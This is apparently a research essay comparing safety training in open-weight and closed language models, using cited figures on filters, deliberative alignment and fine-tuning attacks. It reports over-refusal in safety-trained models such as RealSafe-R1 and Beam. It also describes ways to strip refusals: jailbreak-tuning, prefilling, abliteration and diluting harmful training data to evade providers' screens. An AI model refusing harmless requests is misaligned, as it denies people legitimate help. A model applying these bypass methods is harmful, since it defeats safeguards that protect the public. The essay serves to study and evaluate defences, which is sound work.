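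Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests. The API blocks 60, the model refuses 30 and the remaining 10 get a harmful answer. The model alone might have refused all 60 blocked requests or answered all of them, so its unfiltered failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

The model answered 10 of the 40 requests that reached it, but this 25% rate is not a reliable estimate for the model alone, because the filter doesn't block requests at random. It probably blocks the most obvious ones, which the model would also have been most likely to refuse. In that case, 25% would be too high. If the filter mostly blocks jailbreaks that would have worked on the model, 25% would be too low.

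We could also learn more about a model's training if blocks by the API's input and output filters were counted separately. An input filter acts before the model does anything, so we can't learn anything about the model from a block. When an output filter blocks an answer, the model has usually started to comply, unless the filter has made a mistake.

### Filters that look like training

The split between API and model refusals also depends on what a service discloses. Claude's service returned a visible notice when it blocked a biology prompt. If another provider's filter returned a polite refusal in its chatbot's usual style, a tester would probably attribute it to the model. Count-based estimates are therefore likely to understate how many refusals come from filters.

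Rerouting is even harder to classify. If the older model that stands in for Fable 5 refuses, the refusal comes from a model, but not the one under test, and only because the classifier rerouted the request. A provider could also add safety instructions to a system prompt that users never see. These would work through the model's own behaviour, but someone who copied the weights wouldn't get them.

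Testers can also mistake a model's own refusal for a filter's block, because refusal training can teach a model to decline in nearly the same words every time. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence of a filter unless the service also reports a block.

### The missing test

Public comparisons by outsiders do not include a current closed model with its filters switched off, facing the same attacks as current open-weight models. Developers sometimes publish results for models without safeguards, as Anthropic did when it tested its classifiers, but they choose the attacks and usually test only their own models this way.

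An outside group could run the test by sending prompts to an unfiltered version of the model on the company's servers, so the company would not have to publish its weights. Companies already make special arrangements for testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that outside evaluators use its API with settings that prevent the company from storing their content, and lists early access to a model snapshot for the UK AI Security Institute. Neither arrangement necessarily means that the filters were off.

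DeepSeek's jailbreak results show what the outcome could look like, because they include two models, each with and without the same filter:

| Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | No filter | DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| V3 | 36.4% | 2.3% |

If R1 without a filter represents the open-weight model on an attacker's computer and V3 with a filter represents the closed service, the gap between them is 83.6 percentage points. If we switch from R1 to V3 first and then add the filter, 49.5 points are attributed to training and 34.1 to the filter. If we add the filter first, 81.6 points are attributed to the filter and only 2.0 to training. Both calculations are correct, so a statement such as "training explains 60% of the gap" is unclear unless it specifies the order.

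Comparing ratios avoids most of this problem. Switching from R1 to V3 divides the rate of unsafe answers by 2.4 without the filter and by 1.9 with it. Adding the filter divides the rate by 20 for R1 and by 16 for V3. In this test, the filter reduced unsafe answers far more than the difference in training did, regardless of which change is made first.

To settle the question for current models, a tester would fill in the same table for several closed and open-weight models, testing each with its developer's own filter and with one public filter used for all. The requests, number of attempts and judge must be the same for every model, and the requests should include harmless ones to detect over-refusal. Attackers should also be free to adapt to each model and filter, since fixed templates probably made DeepSeek's filter look more effective than it is. The closed models' failure rates without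 filters would then show how much of their advantage comes from training.

Repeating the test with prefilling and fine-tuning would show how much protection would remain if a closed model's weights leaked. Companies haven't volunteered for this, perhaps partly because thieves would learn from a bad result that the stolen model would be easy to misuse.

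## 2025 and 2026: published safety training in open-weight releases

Nobody has published a test of current closed models with their filters off, but open-weight models trained with the same methods can provide indirect evidence. If better training made closed models robust, the same training should make open-weight models robust too, at least against people who can only send prompts. The clearest case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 after training them with several of the methods it uses on its closed models.

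Training methods reach open-weight models in several ways. Developers can copy a method that a laboratory describes in a paper, or train on a dataset that researchers have published. They can also train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. A company that sells closed models can use its own data and code to train an open-weight model without publishing either.

### The main methods

Preference training is the usual starting point, and Meta used it on Llama 2. People or an AI judge compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that

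P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If a refusal scores 2 points higher than a harmful answer, the reward model predicts that a rater would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Constitution-based feedback needs fewer human ratings. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original version, in which people write principles and the model criticises its own answers against them. The developer then trains the model on the results, without human-labelled examples of safe answers.

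The instruction hierarchy sets out which instructions a model should follow when those from the company hosting it, the developer of an app and the user conflict. The model's developer teaches it this order of priority by training it on examples of such conflicts.

Deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method, trains a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers. Usually, the developer gives a model the policy and a request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge discards the bad attempts, and the developer trains on the good ones with the policy removed, so the model being trained has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

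Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, act on the model's activations instead of its answers. If h_old stands for the activations before training and h_new for those after it, the training minimises

- max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text, which pushes the activations towards a right angle with the old ones, and
- ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text, which keeps them where they were.

A model trained with circuit breakers should produce nonsense once it starts a harmful answer, even if the attacker wrote the opening. This targets the weakness that prefilling exploits more directly than ordinary refusal training does. However, neither OpenAI's list of safety methods for gpt-oss nor the one for Beam, a newer open-weight model discussed below, includes circuit breakers.

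### gpt-oss compared with o4-mini

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models using deliberative alignment and taught them to follow the instruction hierarchy. It also removed some hazardous material from the pre-training data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. It compared the results with those of o4-mini, a closed reasoning model that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches in ability.

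The table gives the share of tests that each model passed. The content and jailbreak scores are simple averages of OpenAI's results by category.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, 11 categories | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Known jailbreaks, 4 categories | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Obeying the system message when the user contradicts it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
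| Withholding a phrase, as the system message asks | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Withholding a phrase, as the developer asks | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Protecting a password in the developer's message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

In refusal tests that used long conversations resembling real traffic, the larger open model did better than o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories and tied in one. It did worse only on help with violent crime, where it passed 81.7% of the tests and o4-mini passed 84.5%. OpenAI mentions this weakness only for the smaller model, but its figures show it for both. An older, easier test no longer separates the models because all of them pass nearly everything.

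The jailbreak scores of gpt-oss and o4-mini are also about equal. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of its usual filters were running on o4-mini during the tests. If they were, gpt-oss matched a filtered closed model without using a filter, which would be even more impressive. If not, the tests compared an open and a closed model without filters, which outsiders have been unable to do. Either way, the result supports the idea that a developer can release open weights with most of a closed model's resistance to ordinary jailbreaks.

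This test is limited, though, because OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its own prompts and didn't adapt them to either model. Every score was also 96% or above, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

#### Why the instruction hierarchy worked less well

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by priority, but the larger gpt-oss model revealed its system prompt in 16.8% of tests, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand why. The same training method can therefore be less effective in an open-weight model than in a closed one, even when one company trains both.

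This failure mostly hurts businesses that build on gpt-oss. If a company used the system message to forbid certain topics, its customers could override that message more easily than they could with o4-mini. OpenAI points out that the company can fine-tune gpt-oss against the jailbreaks it encounters. The hierarchy doesn't stop people who run the weights themselves, since they write the system message.

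OpenAI also deliberately put no direct pressure on the models' written reasoning during training, because earlier research had found that models penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them while still misbehaving. The reasoning can therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

#### What outsiders found

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. For each of five sets of requests, the researchers took the result of the most successful of several attacks, then averaged the five results. Some of the attacks supplied the opening of the model's answer.

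Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding by Struppek and colleagues that prefilling worked on more than 90% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues didn't adapt their openings to each model, while Struppek and colleagues tried many strategies and counted the best. Both results are consistent with gpt-oss-120b having better refusal training than other open models but still failing when an attacker can choose the right opening.

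### Retraining R1's smaller relatives

Two experiments in April 2025 tested whether people outside a laboratory could reuse its safety training methods. They used the models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason like R1.

Wang and colleagues wanted a cheap, public version of deliberative alignment. OpenAI's version depended on proprietary data and an expensive training process, so they built their own:

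1. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000.
2. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, using the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.
3. R1 read each instruction with the relevant policy, then wrote its reasoning and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.
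5. From these, the researchers chose 1,000 that covered the kinds of harm and the sources evenly.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on this set took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The table gives the average share of safe answers on four tests and the average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Safe answers, before → after | Ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
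| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40 percentage points and ability fell by 1.1. The gain probably isn't just memorisation, because safety on a set of adversarial jailbreak prompts rose by 35 points. But the score on JailbreakBench, one of the four tests, may be too high, because JailbreakBench borrowed some requests from HarmBench, which was also a source for the training data.

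The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. On the two smallest models, the 1,000 examples beat an earlier public set of 40,000 by about 21 points. Using examples that GPT-4o had scored lower reduced results by 12 points. Removing the written reasoning from the examples lowered results by an average of 18.5 points on the three models tested. Chat models that don't reason before answering did better with examples that contained only the answers, so a dataset that suits one kind of model may suit another less well.

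#### RealSafe-R1 and the cost of refusing too much

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 15,000 safety training examples, two thirds direct harmful requests and the rest jailbreaks. They had R1 write the examples. They first tried giving it policies, as in deliberative alignment, but R1's reasoning sometimes bypassed a strict rule by assigning the request to a category with a looser one. They settled for requests that any model should clearly refuse and a general instruction to look for risks and refuse if it found any.

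In the PAIR attack, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table gives PAIR results on the StrongREJECT scale, where 0 is a harmless answer and 1 is a fully useful harmful answer.

| Model | Harm score under PAIR | General ability | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 37.6 → 37.4 | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.61 → 0.11 | 55.7 → 56.0 | 90.0% → 9.6% |
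| Llama 8B | 0.71 → 0.25 | 54.1 → 55.1 | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.72 → 0.15 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.73 → 0.27 | 69.7 → 70.3 | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model went from answering nine in ten safe prompts to answering one in ten, a much larger change than the "slight increase" in refusals that Zhang and colleagues describe. The prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, so everyday use should be less affected, but a business would struggle to use such a model for anything near a sensitive subject. Mathematics and coding scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

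The likely cause is that every training example was a refusal. STAR-1 had a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues tried adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data. The share of harmless prompts that two of their models answered then rose from 69% to 78%, while average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

These experiments show that outsiders can add a lot of refusal training to an open model for little money. Neither team's main tests included an attacker who prefills answers, so the experiments don't show that the retrained models would resist one. Both teams also retrained smaller models in the R1 family rather than R1 itself.

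### Beam, a documented case of copying

The American startup Reflection AI released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam has 501 billion parameters, so it is a much more serious test of whether published methods work for other developers.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that explicitly follows deliberative alignment. After a judge removes the bad attempts, Reflection adds a step in which a separate model rewrites the remaining reasoning to read like general thinking about safety rather than a recital of the policy. Some training examples start with turns in which the model has already misbehaved, and teach it to recover and refuse. This resembles the remedy for prefilling that Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed in 2024.

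Reflection then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of direct requests, long conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools. An AI judge rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. For jailbreaks, Reflection also gave the judge the plain request that the jailbreak disguised, which made the judge more accurate.

Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on its own suite of human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial. The table gives results for 10 of the models. The first column of figures shows the average refusal rate across 15 kinds of harm, and the last shows refusals in a sample of 100,000 ordinary user prompts.

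| Model | Harmful requests refused | Biological weapons only | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 83.3% | 2.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.1% | 78.1% | 4.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (14 kinds of harm) | 76.2% | 61.1% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 63.0% | 2.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.8% | 65.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 57.0% | 2.2% |
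| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 59.9% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.5% | 24.4% | 2.0% |

For harmful requests, including those about biological weapons, the figures count both outright refusals and answers that turn to something safer, such as prevention advice. The figures for ordinary prompts count only outright refusals. A vague answer to a harmful request counts as a failure even if it leaves out the dangerous details, so the remaining 11.1% for Beam is not an attack success rate in the usual sense.

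Beam's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Reflection used this suite to guide the training and the judge that rewarded Beam applied almost the same pass-or-fail rule as the test. Beam also answered only 81.5% of the suite's harmless requests and 70.8% of the grey-area requests it should have answered. Its low refusal rate on ordinary prompts suggests that it is overcautious mostly on sensitive subjects.

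The comparison is still useful because Beam and gpt-oss, the two models in the table whose developers describe using deliberative alignment, are both near the top. This is consistent with the method working outside OpenAI, but both companies also spent heavily on other safety work, and Muse Glimmer did about as well.

### Open releases from companies with closed models

Like OpenAI, Meta now offers both open-weight and proprietary models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, released on October 15, 2026, as a version of a model that Meta had kept closed. Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

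Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the original closed model. Meta judged that, without safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach the company's "high risk" category, and it released the model with several layers of protection. Some of those layers can't accompany downloaded weights. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the open model additional safety training for this reason, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release.

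The open version may therefore have more protection in its weights than the closed one. If that becomes common, a company's open models could appear safer than its closed ones when only the weights are compared, even though filters still make the closed services harder to misuse.

However, a company that sells closed models doesn't necessarily release safe open-weight ones. Google and ByteDance both sell closed models, but in tests by Li and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 was among the three safest families and ByteDance's Seed-OSS was among the three most vulnerable.

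### What other developers disclose

For most open-weight models, the evidence that a developer adopted a particular method is much thinner.

| Model | What the developer describes | Is adoption documented? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Deliberative alignment, instruction hierarchy, filtered pre-training data | Yes |
| Beam | Reasoning over a policy, then reinforcement learning on safety tasks | Yes, with data proportions |
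| Llama 2 | Safe demonstrations and preference training with a safety reward model | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning that included a reward for harmlessness | Yes, in outline |
| Muse Spark Open | "Additional safety post-training" | Yes, but the announcement names no method |
| Qwen3 | A separate safety experiment on one small model | Not for the released models |
| GLM-4.5 | A score on a safety test | No, only inferred from behaviour |

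The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, using harmful and adversarial prompts from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. The team judged the result with two models other than Qwen3Guard, its own safety classifier, in case the trained model had only learned to score well on that classifier. The experiment shows that the team had a working method, but not that it used the method on the Qwen models that people download.

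The safety score in *GLM-4.5* (2025) raises a different problem. GLM-4.5 got 89.87 on SafetyBench, level with 89.71 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 and 90.48 for Kimi K2. But SafetyBench consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether a model can recognise the safe option. A model can know that an act is illegal and still explain how to do it. Li and colleagues found GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller version, less safe than an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that was more than a year older. (Huawei's own openPangu was also less safe than that Llama, so the researchers evidently didn't favour their employer.)

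Refusals have nevertheless become more common in several model families. Li and colleagues found that newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models were generally safer than older ones, and that attacks succeeded 40.2% less often on Mistral's December 2025 model than on one from 2023. In Reflection's tests, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 23.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash than for V4 Flash, and 7.5 points higher for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5.2. These developers must have changed something, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was a published method, a private one or more data.

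### Why copying a model's answers is a weak route

A model trained on another model's answers learns the behaviour in those answers. If they are mostly helpful replies to ordinary questions, few of them will teach it to refuse. This probably helps explain why Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, did much worse than Llama 2-Chat in HarmBench.

The models that learned to reason from R1 have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found them consistently less safe than the models they were based on. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Llama model distilled from R1 gave safe answers 55.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% for Meta's chat version. Wang and colleagues describe the chat version as a safety-trained sibling, so the distilled model may never have had that safety training, in which case distillation didn't remove it.

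STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 show that the choice of training examples matters more than the teacher model's reputation for safety. R1 often complied with harmful requests, but it produced good examples of refusals once researchers gave it a safety policy or instruction and discarded its failed responses. A closed model can help select the examples, as GPT-4o did, without writing any of the answers.

Later training can also weaken refusals, so it matters when developers add safety data. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added it to small Qwen3 models before the usual instruction training. The models kept much of the safety benefit after instruction training on general data alone, so the method could help developers whose customers will fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes.

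### What doesn't spread with a paper

Reflection's report describes the procedure for Beam's safety training but doesn't supply the fresh attacks that were probably its most important input. In each round, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that made it misbehave or refuse needlessly, and added the successful ones to the next round's data. It supplemented these with human-written jailbreaks from vendors and synthetic ones from Gray Swan. A competitor that copies the procedure has to find or buy its own attacks.

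Safety training appears to take little compute by comparison. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in the first stage of training for Beam's safety model and 5% of the mixture in the reinforcement-learning stage. Balancing safety and helpfulness is harder. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced helpful answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. When Reflection merged the safety model with one trained for coding and reasoning, most of the lost helpfulness returned, but about half of the added safety disappeared. To detect these changes, Reflection had to run repeated tests during training, using conversations that people had written and labelled.

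Model size seems to matter too. In an early version, Reflection kept the data and recipe fixed and increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Needless refusals fell by 48.7%, while success on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. A small developer could follow the same recipe exactly and still get a model that refuses far too often, as RealSafe-R1's smallest models did.

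Continual retraining carries over to open-weight models even less well, because attackers can keep using an old model after its developer publishes a better one. OpenAI also warns that companies using gpt-oss may have to recreate the safeguards that OpenAI includes in its own services.

Li and colleagues interpret the large differences between model families as signs of how much each developer invested in safety, but they had no spending figures, and differences in skill or priorities could produce the same pattern. Cost alone is still a poor excuse for the models with the weakest safeguards. The STAR-1 dataset had been public since April 2025 and consisted of reasoning generated by DeepSeek's own R1, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on it took less than an hour. DeepSeek's later V4 Flash still refused only 24.4% of the harmful requests about biological weapons in Reflection's test.

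## 2024 to 2026: attempts to make safety training survive fine-tuning

One developer can copy another's safety training, but anyone who downloads the resulting weights can keep training them. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat by fine-tuning them on only ten harmful examples. Newer models have had much more safety training, but tests since then give no sign that they are harder to change, and a few suggest they are easier. Some researchers have therefore tried to train resistance to fine-tuning into the weights, while some developers have tried to leave dangerous abilities out of the model.

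### GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude beside a version of R1

*Illusory Safety*, which Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI published in February 2025, compared three closed models with one open-weight model after similar fine-tuning attacks. The closed models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. The open-weight model was R1-70B, the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The researchers did not fine-tune the full R1.

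Murphy and colleagues used a method called jailbreak-tuning, which adds the same jailbreak to every harmful example in the training data and to the requests sent to the model after training. This in effect trains the model to be susceptible to that jailbreak. They suspect that the method works better than training on plain harmful examples because it concentrates the training on one weak point.

Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and the highest StrongREJECT harm score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, every model scored over 80% and rarely refused. The results can't be used to rank the models by durability, because the amount of harmful training data ranged from 100 examples for GPT-4o and Claude to 5,000 for Gemini. But they don't suggest that the closed models' refusals were harder to remove.

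Murphy and colleagues also made a version of R1-70B that had a harm score over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They reported a lower-scoring version whose answers were usually detailed. A very high harm score after fine-tuning can therefore come from a damaged model.

Because their models were closed, the three companies could have protected them in a way that DeepSeek could not, but they mostly did not. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the answers would have stopped these attacks on the closed models, and wrote that developers barely seemed to be trying.

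### Newer closed models were sometimes easier to change

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July and attacked several generations of closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning consistently brought models close to the maximum harm score. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, while jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes.

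The attack usually left the models' general abilities intact. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scored about the same as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning, not just jailbreak-tuning.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues had used a secret trigger to hide a model's bad behaviour from testers. Murphy and colleagues found that a trigger could also make the behaviour worse. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave it a harm score of about 0.35 out of 1, and tying the same behaviour to a recognisable cue could double that score. The effect was inconsistent in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and nobody has explained why.

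#### How the providers screened training data

In 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which sold fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, screened customers' training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Researchers got past both screens by hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

This kind of screening still has some value, because it forces the attacker to dilute the harmful data. When the researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmful data alone, its harm score was around 50 percentage points higher than with the diluted data. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, probably because the diluted data had already brought its score close to the maximum. A screen that only kept the share of harmful examples low would therefore have protected Gemini 1.5 Flash fairly well but Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly at all.

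Murphy and colleagues report that newer models looked more vulnerable in several cases but not all, possibly because more capable models learn more from a few examples, which would help an attacker as much as an ordinary customer. In open-weight models, ten harmful examples could still remove almost all refusals, the same number that had worked in 2023.

One result suggests that better training could help. Jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. If the two weaknesses are related, training a model to resist a jailbreak prompt might also make the model harder to fine-tune with that jailbreak. The researchers warn that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well on their own.

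OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from fine-tuning weights they have already downloaded, so any resistance to the removal of safety training has to be built into the weights.

### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing as it is now. TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method from 2024, rewards it for still refusing after somebody has tried to change it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the procedure, which repeats these steps:

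1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the current model on harmful data for several steps.
2. Measure how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the next attacked version will lean more towards refusing.

The training also penalises changes to the model's predictions and activations on harmless text, since otherwise the easiest way to resist an attack would be to become useless. The quantity that TAR minimises is therefore

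average harm after a simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability,

where λ sets how much the developer cares about the second part.

A later method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Let g_harm be the gradient for learning harmful answers and g_good the gradient for learning ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful data, the model's error on ordinary data changes by about

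−η × ‖g_good‖ × ‖g_harm‖ × cos(angle between them).

Normally the two gradients may be largely unrelated. SEAM trains the model so that they point in opposite directions, which makes the cosine negative and the whole expression positive. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues had called such self-destructing models a promising direction.

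#### Small changes to the attack

TAR can train a model only against attacks that its developers simulate, and a real attacker may use a different one. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that minor changes to a fine-tuning attack could defeat defences that had looked durable in the papers that introduced them, and that even careful evaluations could easily overstate durability. Kuo and colleagues likewise describe the changes needed as trivial. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning*, by July 2025 researchers had proposed many tamper-resistant methods but had not shown any of them to be robust.

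#### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a protected model. They applied TAR and SEAM to small open models and attacked them with prefilling and with abliteration, the edit that removes the internal signal for refusal. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Version of the model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
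|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Original | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. This makes sense, because its defence targets attacks that follow the gradient on harmful data, and abliteration doesn't use that gradient.

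TAR did better, but it's hard to say by how much, because Kuo and colleagues report two different sets of results for the same full attack. The attack's success rate against TAR is 62% in one set and 68% in the other on AdvBench, but 33% and 77% on HarmBench. TAR therefore stopped either about two-thirds of the HarmBench attacks or less than a quarter. The TAR model also complied with 29% of HarmBench requests without any attack, four times the rate of the original model, so the training appears to have weakened ordinary refusals on that set.

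The abliteration rates count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, so they have the earlier problem of comparing many tries with one. A version picked at random succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests to the SEAM model. But an attacker can find the more effective versions by trying them on other requests first. Ten versions chosen this way reached 85% of the full success rate on average.

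Prefilling looks weak in this test because the researchers used one generic opening for every request. Struppek and colleagues tailored the openings to the topic or the model and got far higher success rates on larger models.

The attacks in the table involve no fine-tuning, so the results don't measure how well TAR and SEAM resist the attacks they were designed for. The results do show that resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough for an open release, since people with the weights will use whichever attack is easiest. Both defences also generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

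The researchers then added abliteration to the attacks used during training. This reduced the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%, and they report that it also made fine-tuning attacks less successful. Coalson and Hong's version, which removes one refusal direction after another during training, worked much better on the small models they tried. Neither study shows that its results would hold for models as large as those developers now release.

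Broader tests are equally discouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announced results from TamperBench, a tool that runs many kinds of tampering attack in a standard way. The team, led by the university and FAR.AI, could modify all 21 open-weight models it tested to bypass their safeguards. However, this count can't show whether models are becoming harder to modify, because a model that took a hundred times as much work would still be one of the 21.

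### OpenAI's test of what gpt-oss could be made to do

If an attacker can always remove a model's refusals, its developer can assess how dangerous the model would be without them. *Illusory Safety* recommended that companies test a model before they add safety training, and assume that it will help with any request to the limit of its abilities.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems.

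The result was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both subjects, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological abilities available to the public compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

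In this study, OpenAI assumed that an attacker could train gpt-oss to do harmful work, and measured how well it would do that work. The finding therefore isn't evidence that gpt-oss keeps its refusals under fine-tuning. It supports the release on the grounds that the model wasn't capable enough for the loss of its refusals to matter much.

The finding applies only to that model at that time. It holds only if OpenAI trained the model about as skilfully as a real attacker would, and later attackers will have better methods and tools. The argument also fails once an open-weight model is capable enough to be dangerous.

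### GLM-5.3 and the price of removing refusals

Anthropic says that this has now happened in cybersecurity. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it in controlled environments specifically to find software vulnerabilities.

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai used systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds. An AI governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before.

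*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of September 29, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, breaks the range down by method.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through its API |
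|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised exercise | 64% | Refused |
| Prefilling the model's reasoning | 92% | Not possible |
| Abliteration | 100% | Not possible |

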